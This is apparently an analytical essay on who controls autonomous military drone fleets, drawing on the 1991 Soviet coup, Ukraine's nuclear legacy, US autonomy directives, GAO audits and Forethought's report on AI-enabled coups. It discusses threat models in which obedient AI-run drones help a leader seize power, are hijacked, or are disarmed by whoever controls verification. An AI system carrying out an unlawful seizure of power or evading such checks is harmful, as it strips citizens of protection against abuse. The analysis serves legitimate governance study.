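The Soviet constitution let the vice president take over if the president could not do his job. Yanayev's claim had the right legal form but rested on the lie that Gorbachev was incapacitated. If that had been true, Yanayev would have been the lawful acting president, and the equipment would have worked no differently. Accounts differ on whether the plotters could have ordered a launch without Gorbachev.

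According to later accounts, the heads of the Soviet air force, navy and strategic rocket forces agreed during the August 1991 coup not to carry out nuclear orders from the plotters. If so, an important safeguard during the three-day coup was these officers' judgment about who was president.

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in newly independent Ukraine. The former Soviet republics agreed that Russia's president would need the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to use the weapons. This gave Ukraine a formal veto, but Moscow kept the codes and control over launches. In 1992 Ukraine claimed administrative control of the strategic forces on its soil and asked the officers there to swear loyalty to it.

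One government could therefore order a launch while another had the weapons, and the state that had created the codes no longer existed. A valid code would have shown that an order came from Moscow, but not that Moscow was entitled to command weapons in another country. Diplomacy settled the dispute. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the warheads, and the last ones left in June 1996, four and a half years after the breakup. A fleet could divide in the same way if 400 of the 1,000 drones were in hangars in a province that declared independence, since the capital would have their keys while the province had their fuel and ground crews.

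### The always/never problem

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the difficulty in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over US nuclear weapons. A government wants its weapons to work whenever the lawful authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Measures that serve one goal tend to undermine the other. A permissive action link, for example, stops a rebellious garrison from using a weapon, but it also stops a loyal garrison that can't get the unlock code.

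Feaver contrasted assertive control with delegative control. Under assertive control, political leaders control the weapons closely, ideally so that the armed forces can't use them without the leaders' help. Under delegative control, leaders give officers the means to use them and trust the officers to act properly. Leaders have more reason to delegate if an attack might leave no time to consult them, and less if they distrust their officers.

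The events of 1991 support arguments both for and against centralised control. It made the Soviet arsenal more vulnerable to the August plotters, because they had to isolate only one man and one of them already held another nuclear briefcase. After the breakup, it also prevented anyone in Ukraine from simply firing the missiles based there.

The lost-link settings of an armed drone involve the same choice. A government that lets its drones attack after losing contact has chosen delegative control, but has delegated the decision to a program instead of an officer.

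### Soldiers can refuse

Feaver was writing about weapons that needed people at every stage. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought argues that replacing those people with obedient machines would remove an important check on power. Today, a coup needs soldiers to cooperate, and they may refuse. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance to the coup.

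Even a modest willingness to refuse can matter. If each of 1,000 drones needs a crew of three, and each person has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order, about 270 crews will include someone who refuses. But 1,000 autonomous drones running the same model will probably all obey or all refuse.

This danger can arise without a secret loyalty. Heads of state often formally command the armed forces, so they have a legitimate reason to ask that machines obey them. Forethought imagines designers rushing to train military robots during a crisis and teaching them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots might then carry out an illegal order from the person entitled to command them.

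Soldiers are an unreliable check, though. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all without autonomous armies. It notes that mature democracies have rarely had military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Elsewhere, plotters have often succeeded by making their victory look inevitable. A machine would not join the winning side out of fear, so one that reliably followed the law might be a better safeguard than a frightened soldier.

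Forethought recommends that military machines follow the law and that no one person be able to direct enough of them to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or require approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto.

Dividing control brings back the always/never problem. Suppose four regional commanders each control 250 of the patrol drones, and each has a 5 percent chance of joining a plot and a separate 10 percent chance of being unreachable. A plotter who needs 750 drones has to win over at least three commanders, and the chance of that is about one in 2,000 if they decide independently. If one commander controlled all 1,000 drones, the chance would be one in 20. But with four commanders, if the country is invaded, there is a 34 percent chance that at least a quarter of the fleet would have nobody to give it orders. The commanders also may not decide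 independently, since the same president can probably dismiss all four.

Specifying what "follow the law" should mean is also hard. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear what a machine should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. A law-abiding drone in Moscow in August 1991 would have had to judge whether Gorbachev was ill, as the coup's leaders claimed. A military leader could use AI to write a persuasive legal justification for a coup, and an enemy could fabricate evidence of a coup to make drones reject a lawful order to defend the country. Forethought expects many people to hesitate to trust machines with such judgments. Current military AI systems are designed to follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for obeying the law.

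A leader who wanted to seize power might remove the rules. Forethought replies that some rules, such as the terms of a supplier's contract, are hard for one side to remove, and that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity. The second reply is stronger, because when Anthropic insisted on its contract terms in 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

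### US rules for autonomous weapons

The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They apply to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and to some less autonomous ones. They don't apply to unarmed platforms, so the patrol fleet would be exempt until some of its drones carried weapons.

The directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity appropriate to the possible consequences of interference by unauthorised parties. Testers have to consider what an enemy might do, and after a weapon enters service, its owner has to watch for changes that call for new tests. But the directive doesn't define an unauthorised party or require regular evidence of who controls a weapon, so it would be of little help to an officer who received conflicting orders from two people claiming to be president.

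The directive requires a weapon to stop or get input from its operator if it can't finish an engagement within its set time and area. This rule could also limit the damage from a hijacking, as long as the hijacker can't change those settings.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both before formal development and before they enter service. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms requires a new review, so someone has to decide which of a manufacturer's 17 updates a year are substantial. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles are exempt if they attack only equipment. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

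All of these officials work for the same defence secretary. They review a weapon before it enters service, but a dispute over command is likely to arise afterwards. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon with DefenseScoop (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about ethics, law, accountability and security.

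President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. No updated text appears to have become public by early December. The White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the rules may remain secret. Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for the use of AI. This is reasonable while everyone agrees who is in the chain, but it offers little protection if people dispute who is at the top.

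Congress may write some of the rules into law. A draft defence bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026 would codify the senior reviews, require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version left more to the Pentagon. In October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

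### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that a four-star officer would lead it. In April, Hegseth had told lawmakers to expect a lower-ranking "sub-unified" command, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Each armed service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

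A one-page memo dated November 30, which Vincent reported on December 2, sets the command's mission and timetable but not its powers. The Pentagon plans to discuss those powers with Congress by December 31 and to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. If Congress doesn't pass a law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could change delegated authority more easily than authority set by statute.

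The mission statement covers building and sustaining unmanned forces, but not who would verify control of them or direct them in battle. Under current law, operational orders go from the president to the defence secretary and then to the combatant commanders. The Senate committee's draft would have a robotics command train the forces and use them through other combatant commands.

An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the committee wanted the command to bring guardrails and authority over testing (*Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*). But a command that bought, operated and tested the drones would be checking its own work. Purchasing decisions are already becoming more centralised. Under the Department of Defense's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, one official makes the main acquisition decisions for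 designated unmanned programmes, unless the secretary or deputy secretary assigns a programme to someone else.

### What auditors have found

Some of the best evidence on the value of an outside check comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), it reported that Pentagon testers had found critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapons they tested during development between 2012 and 2017. A team of two got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another programme, the developers had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test. Some officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed the test results as unrealistic. In 2021 the GAO found that three of five weapons contracts it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded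 them.

The GAO didn't name the weapons, and the tests are too old to show how secure today's drones are. But the tests are a good reason not to rely on assurances from the people who build and run a system.

The Pentagon now has fewer people to carry out such tests. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Hegseth cut the staff of its operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. They add that the June memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable but doesn't specify which office should check this. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft would give the test office responsibility for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

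A separate Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A GAO audit found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The audit shows that a government can create a body to check its AI systems and then leave it understaffed, though the audit did not examine whether anyone could hijack a weapon.

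### A different arrangement in Germany

Germany's constitution gives command of the armed forces to the defence minister in peacetime and to the chancellor in a state of defence. Parliament normally has to approve the change to a state of defence by a two-thirds majority, with the consent of the chamber representing the states. A German drone fleet might therefore have to take orders from a different official after a vote. A drone could check a signed notice of the vote, but it would have to trust whoever signed it.

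Parliament also appoints a commissioner for the armed forces, who can visit any unit without warning and demand to see files. The defence minister can refuse only for compelling reasons of secrecy and has to justify the refusal to parliament's defence committee. This gives an outside body access to the armed forces without giving it command of them. German soldiers must not obey an order if doing so would be a crime. These rules were not written for autonomous machines, and a drone can't be prosecuted for obeying a criminal order.

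### Who could be the verifier?

If command is in dispute, it matters who employs the people who run the verifier that checks the drones' evidence.

| Possible verifier | Independence from the fleet's commander | Speed | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operating command | None | Seconds to minutes | Full |
| A separate service | Some, though both may answer to the same minister | Minutes, if it receives the evidence directly | High |
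| An inspector general | More, but the head of government may be able to dismiss the inspector | Usually weeks or months | Broad, with exceptions |
| A legislature | High, unless the commander's allies control it | Usually months | Often limited to certain members and staff |
| A court | High, if judges are secure in their jobs | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Mostly what the parties provide |

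The operating command is the obvious choice for routine checks because it has the radio links and technical staff. It can detect when an outsider has altered a drone, but it is the wrong body to check a commander who has joined a coup.

A separate service can be nearly as fast. The United States tried a version of this under a 1946 law that gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces objected that they might not get the weapons in time in a surprise attack. Presidents gradually transferred custody to the military, which had nearly all the weapons by the late 1960s. The government had moved towards delegative control, relying more on coded locks and less on a separate custodian.

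Inspectors general can read documents and interview staff, but their independence has limits. The US defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, such as operational plans, but must tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed that inspector and more than a dozen others. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

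Legislatures and courts are better placed to decide who is entitled to command, but they are slow. When the GAO published its audit of AI oversight on October 14, 2026, the staffing figures in it were about eight months old. Judge Lin's main ruling in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon came six months after the president's order. A coup might be over in three days, as the Soviet coup attempt was in 1991.

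It therefore makes sense to have a separate service check the drones every few minutes and a court or legislature decide who is entitled to command them. Someone would still have to change the keys to match the decision, and plotters would have a strong reason to arrest that person.

### The verifier's own power

Whoever runs the verifier gains a new way to control the fleet. If the drones need a recent pass from the verifier before they may use weapons, its operator can disarm them by withholding the pass. An intruder or a plotter who took over the verifier could do the same.

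One option is to let the verifier assess the fleet but not command it, as the standard model of attestation already does. A verifier that can only report can't ground the drones or send them anywhere. But a commander who is part of a plot can ignore its reports, so the reports are useful only if they also reach someone else who can act on them.

The drones could instead send the same signed evidence to several bodies. If one body falsely reported that the fleet had failed, the others could contradict it. This gives more people access to sensitive information about the drones, which a government may reasonably dislike. The bodies also need their own copies of the reference values and the skill to check them, or they will only repeat what the commander tells them.

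If the verifiers can ground the fleet, a government can require several of them to agree. If two of three must agree and each independently has a 5 percent chance of falling under a plotter's control, the risk of misuse is 0.73 percent, as with the three key holders discussed earlier. If the same president appoints all three, the risk may be much closer to 5 percent. Requiring agreement also makes it harder to ground a fleet that has been stolen.

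The three Soviet commanders who reportedly agreed to disobey the plotters could act as a check because launch orders depended on forces under their command, even though they were not official verifiers. If a government automates those positions, it will have to decide who else should be able to stop an unlawful order, and that person will also be able to stop a lawful one.
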